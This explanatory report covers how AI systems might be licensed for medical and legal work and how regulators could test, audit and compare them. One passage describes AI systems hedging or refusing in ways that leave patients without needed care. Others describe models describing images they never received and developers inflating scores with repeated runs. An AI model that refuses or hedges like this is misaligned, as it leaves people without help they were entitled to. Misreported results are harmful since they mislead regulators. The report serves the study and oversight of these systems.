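# Testing, logging and auditing an AI system before it is licensed for professional work

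## What it would mean to license an AI system

Under professional licensing, the law reserves certain work, such as prescribing medicines or conducting litigation, for people whom a public body has approved. That body, such as a state medical board or a solicitors' regulator, is the licensing authority, and the reserved work is a professional role. Licensing developed around human applicants, and many of its procedures, such as examinations, residencies and disciplinary hearings, are designed for them.

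AI systems have begun to do some of this work. In Utah, a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions under an agreement with the state, and in England the law firm Garfield.Law uses AI to prepare claims for unpaid debts. In December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc, an AI agent that adjusts insulin doses and orders laboratory tests within limits set by a clinician. That example comes from BOC's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026), slides by a lawyer at the Federation of State Medical Boards who was speaking personally. A system is autonomous if its decisions take effect without a person approving each one first. Most of the argument over licensing such systems has so far taken place in American medicine.

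### What a human licence certifies

A licence certifies that a person knows enough, has practised under supervision and has behaved acceptably, and that someone can discipline them if their conduct falls short. For an American doctor, the evidence is an accredited degree and national board examinations, then a period of supervised clinical training, according to a table comparing human and AI licensing from Penn LDI, a health-economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Hospitals also approve each doctor for particular procedures, review the results and can suspend those privileges. State boards investigate complaints and can fine a doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence.

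A professional licence implies many abilities that nobody has tested. A candidate who answers pharmacology questions correctly can almost certainly also read a label, notice that a patient is confused and admit to being unsure, because these abilities tend to come together in people. Software can have one of them without the others. In the Medscape article *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, uses the term "fragile frontier" to describe how a model can excel on one test and fail badly on the next. He wants tests designed for AI instead of adapted board examinations.

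A single AI system can also do the work of many professionals, so one flaw can affect far more people. Suppose 500 doctors each renew 2,000 prescriptions a year. If one of them wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, the mistake can affect at most 2,000 renewals. If a single AI system handles all one million renewals and has the same flaw, the mistake can affect every patient who takes that pair of drugs, and there is no colleague who prescribes differently and notices it. But one repair also corrects the error everywhere, and an authority can test the system on the same case ten thousand times, far more than any human candidate would tolerate.

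Software also changes faster than a doctor's habits, which drift over years. A developer can replace the model behind a service overnight, and the Medscape article warns that updates could shift a tool's answers away from the task for which it was approved. An authority therefore has to specify exactly what it has licensed. The natural unit is the system version, meaning one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools, data sources and ordinary software. Changing any part makes a new version, so a service that refreshes its drug-interaction list every week produces 52 versions a year. No authority will repeat a full assessment for each one, so the authority would have to decide in advance which changes require which retests.

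Suspending a doctor protects that doctor's patients and warns other doctors that they could lose their livelihoods. Suspending an AI system also protects the people it serves, but any deterrent effect falls on the people and firms behind it, which is why so much of the legal argument concerns who should hold the licence.

### Scope of practice

A licence's scope of practice is the list of tasks, clients and conditions it covers. A doctor's licence is broad, and the law relies on doctors to recognise the limits of their competence. If an authority cannot rely on an AI system to do the same, it has to write those limits into the licence.

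The most detailed scheme for doing so is that of Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. They grade clinical autonomy in five levels:

- A0: the system supplies information.
- A1: it gives advice.
- A2: it prepares an action and a person confirms it.
- A3: it acts by itself within set bounds.
- A4: it manages care adaptively.

A grade applies to one task and one action within a particular workflow, so the same software can have several grades at once. A system that drafts a prescription renewal and waits for a doctor to approve that patient's case is at A2. If it sends the renewal to the pharmacy without approval for that case, it is at A3. Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary.

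Liu and Liu would record the permissions and operating conditions in an "automation scope of practice". A safety case would accompany it, a document that ties each permission to evidence from the deployment it covers and states the remaining risks. If the conditions supporting a permission no longer hold, the permission is narrowed or lapses. They add that their grades classify actions but do not show that any action is safe, and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for many tasks.

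### Four legal routes

An AI system can take on work reserved for licensed professionals by four routes. Two are in use in the United States, and the other two exist mainly as proposals.

| Route | Who holds the permission | What the authority looks at | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device approval | The manufacturer | A product and its stated use | In use |
| Regulatory sandbox | The firm that signs the agreement | A limited trial on agreed conditions | In use in some states |
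| Licence for the firm | The company that runs the service | The service, its records, its insurance and its responsible staff | Model bills |
| Licence for the system | The AI system, through its developer | Competence, supervised work, later conduct | Academic proposals |

Device approval is the established route. *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, a viewpoint in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025), reports that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as "software as a medical device", mostly for narrow tasks. It argues that the framework fits generative models badly, for three reasons summarised by Dattani (2025) in *From Software to Practitioner*. First, device review assumes a product that doesn't change, but developers update generative models often. Second, it assumes a narrow label, such as "classifies high-risk lung lesions", but one general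 model might read a scan, dose a drug and counsel the patient. Third, it assumes a single manufacturer, but a modern product may combine one company's model with another company's plug-ins. Much software avoids review altogether, because US law exempts some low-risk tools that merely support a clinician's decision. The Medscape article reports that nearly all AI platforms describe themselves that way.

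A regulatory sandbox lets a government waive named rules for a limited trial, on agreed conditions. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas, Texas and Utah had enacted sandboxes for health AI and seven more states had bills pending, according to BOC's slides. The slides raise the question of who the gatekeeper is in each. In Utah it was the state's AI office, which refused the medical board's request to suspend the prescription agreement. A commentary from Penn LDI expressed doubt that existing law allowed the Utah pilot at all. A sandbox can produce evidence about a system, but the concept doesn't include a standard for how much evidence is enough to end the trial and grant permanent permission.

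*The AI Medical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) is the most detailed text for licensing the firm. It is a model bill that an American policy group wrote for state legislatures to copy. The licensed company becomes a new type of healthcare provider and must name a responsible official. Each licence has an autonomy grade: L1 for advice in critical conditions, L2 for action under human supervision, and L3 for independent action. Companies at L2 and L3 could order tests and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances. The first licence is provisional and lasts up to two years, and the board grants a full licence if it finds that the service has met published safety benchmarks. To move from L2 to L3, a company must submit data from the provisional period showing that its service at least matched human benchmarks. Companies must also store a snapshot of every version they deploy, including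 the model's weights and instructions, for two years, so that an auditor can replay the logic behind a given patient's treatment. The board could issue subpoenas, impose fines, and suspend or revoke the licence.

These are serious powers, and the snapshot rule deals with overnight change better than most alternatives. The bill is much weaker on what happens before a service treats its first patient. The board has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if there is an ethics review. If the board misses the deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional licence for up to 90 days, once its official swears that it meets the insurance, safety and reporting requirements. A service could therefore start treating people before anyone at the authority has judged its evidence. Any rule that materially restricts what the services may do also needs a two-thirds vote and written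 findings of a risk to patients.

The approach has spread. The August revision of Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) keeps the two-year provisional licence and requires "wind-down" plans to protect continuity of care. ALEC, a network that circulates model bills among state legislators, likewise defines the licence holder as "a corporate or legal entity" in its *Clinical AI Services Act*.

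### Licensing the system as a practitioner

Bressman and colleagues wrote while Congress was considering the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill that would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. They thought independent practice might still be too ambitious. They modeled their approach on physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who work under supervision that varies with the task. Their precedent was licensing in the late nineteenth century, which responded to public worry about quack remedies and uneven training. The following account of their process combines Dattani's summary with the table at Penn LDI.

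1. The developer applies for a core licence for the base model and states the competencies that the licence should cover.
2. The model takes technical tests in those competencies, the counterpart of national board examinations, and has to reach minimum scores.
3. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, in what the proposal calls an AI "residency".
4. The licence lists the approved functions, the patient groups and the degree of autonomy, with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each function.
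5. Each health system's own AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, monitors quality and can switch the model off.
6. Every year the model repeats updated benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and the board receives measures of its clinical performance.
7. A board handles complaints. It can put the model on probation, demand a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke the licence, and it keeps a public database of disciplined models.

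Under the proposal by Bressman and colleagues, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for harm when the model has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function, while the developer would be liable when it acts more autonomously on lower-risk work. They would prefer a new federal digital licensing board to run the system, but they also outline an alternative that uses existing bodies. The FDA would still assess models before release, so developers would not have to apply separately in 50 states, and state medical boards would take on continuing oversight and discipline.

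The plan handles competence and supervised experience well but is less convincing on how to deal with changes to the model. A yearly retest shows how the model performed on the day of the test, and the developer may release several new versions before the next test. Bressman and colleagues make a similar complaint about device review, and a yearly licence has part of the same problem unless new versions trigger their own checks. Bressman told Medscape that the proposal was ambitious, faced resistance and left many details to work out.

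A more specific version appeared in April 2026, when Alon Bergman, also at Penn, published "A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI" in *JAMA* with Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel. Bergman explained it to Penn LDI with the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. An AI system for that clinic would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), and on any relevant specialty board examination. It would then work in the clinic under supervision, with human clinicians reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately over a set number of patients. It would receive a licence only after passing both stages, and only for a defined scope in that setting. It might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician, and it would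 hand over any case that looked serious or fell outside its scope. The licence would need renewing every one or two years. A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify systems. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would keep control of scope, supervision and enforcement.

The median is a stricter bar than human candidates face, since about half of them score below it. It is probably also the easiest part of the scheme to satisfy. According to BOC's slides, OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, has a self-reported perfect score on USMLE-style questions. If all leading systems pass the examination, it no longer separates safe ones from unsafe ones, and the licensing decision would depend almost entirely on the supervised period. The scheme still needs numbers for that period's "adequate performance" and "set patient volume".

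Tying the licence to a setting improves on a core licence for a base model, because the same model behaves differently with other instructions, tools and patients. Bergman remarked of a White House order on reviewing frontier models that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", and this also applies to licensing. He cites the history of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, as proof that good results from a vendor do not guarantee good results locally.

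The editorial that accompanied the first proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), was friendly but unconvinced, calling the idea "a clever thought experiment". It accepted the analogy up to a point, because probabilistic models make mistakes that resemble human ones, such as gaps in knowledge and lapses of judgement, but it raised three reservations. First, someone must still assess a model's specific potential for harm before anyone uses it, so some central regulation will probably have to remain. Second, who takes responsibility for the model's decisions and who pays for its errors is still a "thorny question". Third, medical boards know how to judge clinicians, but they and similar bodies may not be able to assemble the expertise to judge AI. Bergman's federal office partly addresses the first and third reservations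 but leaves liability unresolved.

### Who should answer for the work

Many critics reject the premise that software can hold a licence. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, a summary from an association of professional regulators, describes an opinion piece that makes one version of this objection. The piece would leave the algorithm unlicensed and place duties on the organisations that develop and deploy it: accuracy testing, disclosure of limitations, human oversight, identification of conflicts of interest, record-keeping, and liability for foreseeable harm. This solves the problem of punishment, because a company has money and a reputation to lose and outlives any one version of its product. It does not establish whether the current version is any good. To check that an organisation had met the duty of accuracy testing, the authority would need the same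 evidence that it would need to license the system.

The medical profession has moved towards refusing to license AI systems. *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026) reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) resolved in June 2026 to study the licensing of autonomous clinical AI. A delegate in that debate repeated a story about a program that mistook a patient's haemoglobin level of 11.2 for an HbA1c result, which measures blood sugar, and diagnosed diabetes. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AMA framework from October under which AI has to earn its authority. By November the AMA had settled against licensing AI, and the headline of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* included the answer "Not AI". Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy to the same effect. These positions rule out licensing the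 system itself but leave the other three routes open, and whatever comes through those routes still has to be judged.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, goes further in *State Medical Boards Should Oppose AI-Enabled Prescription Renewal Systems*, a letter of July 2026 that ten other organisations signed. It argues that prescribing, diagnosis and treatment recommendations should each remain attributable to a licensed clinician who has meaningfully reviewed the patient's circumstances. In its view, even a seemingly clerical prescription renewal needs this review, because the patient's condition may have changed, a blood test may be overdue, or a new drug may interact with the old one. The group also asks for disclosure to patients, coordination with federal regulators, and preserved records of what information the system relied on, what it recommended and how the clinician responded.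 It objects that published support for such systems rests on simulations, company-written preprints and internal comparisons.

The letter itself acknowledges a problem with this position, warning that under pressure of volume, supervision can turn into "rubber-stamp approval". If reviewers do this, a clinician's signature provides someone to blame but little protection. Public Citizen proposes making boards demand documents that show when clinicians step in, override or reject the system's output. An opinion piece in *JAMA* in August 2026, also co-written by Emanuel, argued instead that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse, and that AI good enough to act alone on some medical tasks will probably exist by 2030. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop for now. Whether review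 helps or harms is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between renewing a statin and assessing chest pain.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents 69 boards but does not itself license anyone, favors stricter control. In May 2026 it set up a workgroup to focus particularly on tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) lists four tasks for the group: assess existing rules and evidence, examine business models that deserve attention, identify gaps and risks to patients, and collect good practice on matters such as oversight, consent, documentation and standards of care. In December the Federation recommended physician-level standards, tighter oversight and clearer accountability for AI that delivers medical services such as diagnosis or prescription renewal,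 as Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*. The recommendations take effect only where state boards adopt them.

A board that did adopt them would need a way to tell whether a system meets a physician's standard, and little now exists to help it do so. Slides for Utah's medical board, on a State of Utah website, list the gaps: no framework for competency, scope or oversight, no standard reporting of near misses and injuries, and no clear boundary between a pilot and ordinary deployment.

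### What the authority has to find out

Whoever ends up holding the licence, the authority faces the same four questions about the system.

Before licensing an AI system, the authority has to know whether it is competent at the tasks in its scope, with the patients or clients it will actually serve. Examinations, simulated cases, trials and supervised practice all provide evidence of this. The authority also has to know whether the system keeps its rules under pressure, for example when a patient lies to obtain a drug or a client insists on a false statement in a court document. A good score on honest questions is little evidence of that. The authority needs to be able to reconstruct what the system did in a given case, months later and after several updates, because without such a record no complaint can succeed and nobody can learn from errors. It also has to decide who does the checking,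 since the developer usually has the best access to the system and the strongest interest in a good result.

Methods exist for all four, but some are much more developed than others. A mature method has a published procedure, known error rates, a pass mark tied to real outcomes, and independent people able to carry it out. The roadside breath test for alcohol is an example. Its procedure is public, its margin of error is known, the legal limit is based on studies of crash risk, and any trained officer can administer it.

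Publishing a test lets other people repeat it and find its faults. The test's error rates also matter because they affect what share of licensed systems are unsafe. Suppose that 20 of 100 systems submitted for a licence are unsafe, and that a test passes 90 per cent of the safe ones. If it also passes 10 per cent of the unsafe ones, 74 systems pass and 2 of them are unsafe, just under 3 per cent. If it passes half of the unsafe ones, 82 pass and 10 are unsafe, about 12 per cent. An authority that does not know which of these tests it is using cannot tell how likely a licensed system is to be unsafe.

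The pass mark is harder to set. Beating the median candidate in an examination is a clear threshold, but it is meaningful only if systems above it harm fewer patients than systems below it, and showing that takes outcome data from real work. Independent testers are needed partly to keep the results honest, but they may be hard to find. An authority can require outside testing and still find that nobody outside the developer has the access, skill or time to do it.

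## Examinations and simulated cases

Applicants are more likely to submit examination results than any other evidence, because a model can finish a full licensing paper in minutes, and assessors can mark its answers against a key and compare its score with decades of human results. Interpreting the score is harder, because examination boards set the pass marks for human candidates.

### How boards set a pass mark

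Many boards set the pass mark using a procedure named after the American psychometrician William Angoff. A panel of practitioners pictures a candidate who is only just fit to practise. For every question, each panellist estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. The board averages the estimates for each question and adds up the averages. If the averages for three questions are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the borderline candidate should get 1.8 of the three right, so the pass mark is 60 per cent. Boards usually check the figure against recent pass rates before adopting it. On the US Medical Licensing Examination, a candidate typically needs to answer about 60 per cent of the questions correctly to pass.

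That is a low figure for someone who is about to prescribe drugs. It is tolerable because the panellists know that the person they are picturing has spent years on wards and will look up a dose instead of guessing. There is also some evidence that marks are related to patient outcomes. Norcini and colleagues found in 2014 that among foreign-trained doctors in Pennsylvania, those with higher scores on one part of the examination had lower death rates among their hospital patients. An authority would need a similar study of AI systems before it could interpret a model's mark in the same way.

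### What a perfect score leaves open

Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence got another perfect score in September, with its Darwin model on MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US examination. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a leading medical model of 2023, had scored 86.5 per cent.

The best-known legal result dates from March 2023, when OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, enough to pass in every American state that uses it. OpenAI put this at about the 90th percentile of candidates. In a 2024 re-analysis, Eric Martínez traced that percentile to a comparison with February sittings, which attract many people who have already failed once. He estimated that among people who passed, GPT-4 was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th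 on the essays. Models have improved greatly since then, but any rule that uses a percentile or a median still has to specify the comparison group.

MedQA's questions and answers have been on the internet for years, so a model may have learned them during training. A high score alone cannot rule out this contamination. An examiner can look for it by keeping some questions private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private sets. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, did this for a medical benchmark and tested the check by deliberately making two models memorise the public cases. Both models then scored almost perfectly on the public set but not on the private one, so the check clearly detected the memorisation. None of the systems they were evaluating showed that pattern. The check takes little effort, but it works only while the private set stays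 private.

Multiple-choice questions also contain hints, because one of the options must be right and a model can often pick it by association without working through the case. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". The clinical content stayed the same, but all six models they tested did worse, with accuracy falling by about 9 to 38 percentage points. Those models are now old, and the new wording may be harder for people too, so the exact figures matter less than the method. An authority could run the same test on any applicant's model in an afternoon.

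Including a scan or photograph in an examination question may not prevent this kind of shortcut. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models scored well on such questions without receiving the images, and sometimes confidently described them anyway. Examiners can assume that a human who passes the radiology questions has looked at the X-rays, but they have to test a model by removing the images and checking whether its score falls.

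Licensing exams contain few questions of the kind that patients ask. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites an evaluation in which physicians judged between 5 and 13 per cent of chatbots' answers to real patient questions unsafe.

### Cases that unfold step by step

An examination question usually supplies the history, the findings and the test results together, so the candidate never has to decide what to ask. In a simulated case the system starts with a few lines and has to find out the rest. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a benchmark of this kind at Microsoft from 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. One opens with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, failing lungs and an abnormal chest scan. The simulation then runs as follows:

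1. The system asks questions about the patient's history and examination, or orders tests by name.
2. A second model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases only the finding requested. It turns away vague requests and gives no hints.
3. The system continues until it commits to a diagnosis, which it cannot take back.
4. A third model, the Judge, compares that diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale written by physicians. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would be largely the same.
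5. A cost estimator adds up the price of the tests, plus $300 for each visit.

Small design choices can spoil a simulation like this. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention. The candidate could infer from this that the test was irrelevant, so the team had the Gatekeeper invent a plausible result instead. Physicians then reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis. The team's own doctors also re-scored 112 diagnoses that the Judge had scored. Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the humans' (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought the Judge had been too strict.

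The price of the tests matters because a system could otherwise score well by ordering everything. In one case, a patient admitted for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, used on its own, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause and ordered a brain scan among other tests. It spent $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. Microsoft's system started with a question about hand sanitiser and reached the right diagnosis for $795. A written question that mentioned the sanitiser would not have tested whether a system could uncover that fact or how much it would spend on tests.

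### MAI-DxO against doctors

The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one picks the tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one monitors cost, and one checks for errors. The panel debates before each step.

Microsoft published the full study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with an announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of the 304 very hard cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that generalist physicians scored 36 per cent with textbooks and online references and 22 per cent without them. On the study's separate set of more typical emergency-department cases, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. A cheaper configuration correctly diagnosed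 81 per cent of the hard cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with.

These margins are large, and the emergency set makes them more convincing. Nori and colleagues acknowledged that none of the patients in the original benchmark was healthy or had a harmless complaint. The team therefore could not measure false alarms, and a system that flagged a possible rare disease in every patient could do well. Typical emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, but an authority licensing a primary-care service would still need many cases in which the right decision is to do very little.

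The human scores depend heavily on the test conditions. Access to references alone raised the physicians' score by 14 points. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) notes that the doctors were not specialists working together, which is how hospitals normally handle cases this hard. An earlier *Science* paper, by Brodeur and colleagues in April 2026, gave a different human baseline for emergency work. According to the abstract reproduced by Medical Brief, it compared second opinions from an AI model and from human experts on randomly selected emergency-room patients. The OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67 per cent of cases and the physicians in 55 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). So "better than a doctor" could mean beating 47 per cent or 55 per cent, depending on who chose the cases and the doctors.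 An authority using such a threshold has to fix the cases and the doctors in advance.

A correct final diagnosis can also hide weak reasoning. Rao and colleagues at Harvard scored models separately on five parts of clinical reasoning. The models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at listing the alternatives a doctor should consider first, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Clinicians use that list to decide which dangerous conditions to rule out early, while they still have little information.

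### Scoring harm, including harm by omission

Accuracy scores weight every mistake equally, so omitting a recommendation for a follow-up call loses the same one mark as missing a heart attack. For licensing, the severity of mistakes matters at least as much as their number, and Wu and colleagues designed their benchmark, NOHARM, to measure severity.

The researchers started with 100 real consultations at Stanford in which a primary-care doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect the patients' identities. They listed actions a doctor might take in each case, 4,249 across all the cases. Three board-certified physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether the doctor should take it. Leaving out an action rated 7 or above is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or below is a harm of commission. The further the rating is from 5, the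 worse the harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. In a simplified example, a patient with an uncomplicated urinary infection should get a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back, and should not get an opioid.

The team reports results for 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before they answer. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 per cent for the best system to 24.6 per cent for the worst, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80 per cent of the severe errors were omissions. The team also scored an imaginary doctor who recommends nothing and found potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases.

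A developer who fears bad publicity can make a system refuse or hedge more often. An examiner who counts only dangerous advice will see an improvement, even though a patient who needed an urgent referral and got a polite refusal is worse off. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, grades omissions from 0 to 4, and the grades vary sharply by topic. In one scenario about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five runs, while Anthropic's Opus model scored 0. GPT-5.2 also scored 0 in several scenarios from another group. Examiners need a rule for missing answers as well. *No-Harm-Jury* put 3,000 questions to a system and scored the 2,849 valid responses. Leaving out the other 5 per cent may be reasonable in research, but in a licensing test a missing answer should count as a failure unless the system handed the case to a person.

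NOHARM's totals probably overstate the danger somewhat. The marking software is strict and often scores an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor reading the advice might well have added. The cases are also puzzling outpatient problems, so the rates don't apply to simple visits or hospital wards. The ranking of systems is more reliable than any single percentage.

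An authority can learn from how the answers were marked, because no public body can pay three specialists to read every answer from every version. Wu and colleagues checked their automatic marker against physicians on 1,410 decisions. It agreed with them at a kappa of about 0.80, and the physicians agreed with one another at 0.78. *No-Harm-Jury* cites Nasser's much worse result for AI judges. When different models gave answers an absolute score, their agreement was 0.042 on a similar scale, which is close to none. The results probably differ because NOHARM's marker only has to decide whether an answer contains an action on a list that specialists have already rated, which is much easier than deciding how good the answer is overall. An authority that uses AI markers should therefore have experts write the list first.

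### Legal and financial work

Law and finance have fewer tests of this kind. The best known is OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, which covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and financial analysts. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals in the same field compared the model's document with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied in about 71 per cent, and models have improved considerably since then.

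Blind comparison suits documents, which have no single right answer, but it measures which document the graders prefer. They might choose a well-organised brief that cites one invented case over a plainer one that is sound, and the client could lose because of the invented citation. The tasks also come with all the necessary files, so they don't test whether the system notices when something is missing.

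A solicitors' regulator could borrow the medical designs. For example, it could test a service that prepares claims for unpaid invoices in England by having a test client supply three invoices. One has already been paid, but this is shown only in a bank statement that the client will send if asked. Another is seven years old, and the time limit for an ordinary contract debt is six years. A competent system asks for the statement, drops the paid invoice, warns about the old one and prepares a claim for the third. Experienced litigators would rate each possible step in advance, as NOHARM's physicians did, so that failing to mention the time limit lowers the score far more than a clumsy sentence does. This is not technically difficult, but somebody has to write several hundred such cases and keep them secret.

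### The model alone and the model with a user

Most simulated cases use a case file in place of a patient. Microsoft's Gatekeeper, for example, answers any specific question in precise clinical language. Real patients don't speak this way, and they often leave out an important symptom because they don't know it is relevant.

Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 members of the public ten written medical scenarios and asked them what was probably wrong and what to do about it, for instance whether to call an ambulance or see a doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when given the scenarios directly, but people using them did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The models alone were right about what to do next in 56.3 per cent of cases, and their users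 in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The revised text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises the study as finding that chatbot users were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and were worse at identifying the condition. Users gave the models incomplete information and had trouble using the suggestions they received.

Bean and colleagues also had other language models play the users, but those simulated conversations did not predict how conversations with human users would go. This is a problem for a licensing authority, because simulated patients make large-scale testing affordable. If a simulated patient volunteers every symptom in order, the test measures the system under ideal conditions. Test designers can write patients who forget, ramble or misunderstand, but they would need recordings of real conversations to know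 whether those patients were realistic.

The chatbots in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and a better model might well ask for information that its user left out. The closest evidence on a newer model comes from a study of doctors. Wu and colleagues had 101 physicians each write management plans for six NOHARM cases, two with conventional resources, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The model helped, whereas in a smaller 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well alone. But the assisted doctors in the newer study still scored below the leading models working alone, and they often left out good recommendations that the model had given them. When they used the model, they exchanged fewer than two messages with it on average. Members of the public,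 who can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, may fall further short of what the model can do alone.

Licensing tests should therefore cover the same combination of people and AI that will do the work. They have to include untrained people if the service advises patients directly, and a clinician if one will approve each decision. The score of a model tested alone comes closest to being relevant when the system will act by itself on structured data, as in some prescription renewals, but even then a patient usually has to answer questions first.

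### Getting the same case right every time

An average score does not directly show how often something will go wrong over a day's work. Suppose that a system is right 95 per cent of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance that it gets ten cases in a row right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60 per cent. For twenty cases it is about 36 per cent. For a 90 per cent chance of getting ten in a row right, the system would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to one case with ten steps, if a mistake at any step ruins the result.

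The same language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Developers usually set the model to generate words partly at random, and a different early word can lead to a different conclusion. Two systems could each score 95 on a single run through 100 cases even if System A always fails the same five cases and System B has a 5 per cent chance of failing any case. If the examiner runs every case ten times, A will get 95 cases right on all ten runs, while B will get only about 60.

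A and B need different remedies. The examiner can study A's five failures, and if they all involve kidney disease, the authority can exclude kidney patients from A's scope of practice. B's failures have no pattern, so the authority cannot exclude them in the same way. A second, independent check on each decision would help B, but it would not help A if the checker failed on the same kinds of cases.

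Published results give indirect evidence of this variation. In an early version of MAI-DxO, one panel got 81.9 per cent of cases right, and combining the answers of several independent panels raised this to 85.5 per cent, so the panels must have answered some cases differently. *IatroBench* gives each response a whole-number grade, so GPT-5.2's average of 3.2 over five runs means that at least one run received a different grade from the others. However, *IatroBench* repeated only 18 of its 60 scenarios and used a single response for each of the rest.

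Applicants can also use repeated runs to make a system look better than it is. If a system answers a given case correctly half the time, it has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of being right on all ten. Researchers sometimes report the first figure, which is sensible when someone can pick out the good answer, as with a computer program that either runs or doesn't. It is less suitable for medical advice because a patient gets only one answer. The authority should ask for the average, the share of cases that were right on every run, and the worst answer to each case, since one dangerous reply in ten is a serious finding even when the other nine are excellent.

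Examiners can also test a system on altered versions of the same case. NOHARM includes 1,000 variants of its 100 cases, in which physicians changed details such as past illnesses without changing the right advice. Every model did worse on the variants, though the clinical search tools' scores fell less than the general models' did. Patients with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words, so testing on variants is closer to real use than running an identical text ten times.

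### Using a pass and a fail

An authority can learn more from a fail than from a pass. A system that cannot handle clean, well-described cases is unlikely to handle messy ones, and the authority can refuse it at little expense and without putting anyone at risk. A pass shows that the system can reach good decisions under test conditions, but not that it will do so for anxious people with incomplete records, or that those people will end up healthier. The *Science* results for MAI-DxO, for example, include no patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians, but it has not given a start date.

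Examinations meet most of the conditions for a mature method. Their procedures are public and many people can run them independently, but nobody has linked a model's pass mark to outcomes. Simulated cases are less settled. Researchers have published good designs and checked the markers, but no authority has an agreed set of cases, and there is no accepted threshold for harm. The best result on the NOHARM benchmark was 2.9 per cent. If that rate carried over to prescription renewals, which it may not, it would be far too high for a service that handles a million of them a year.

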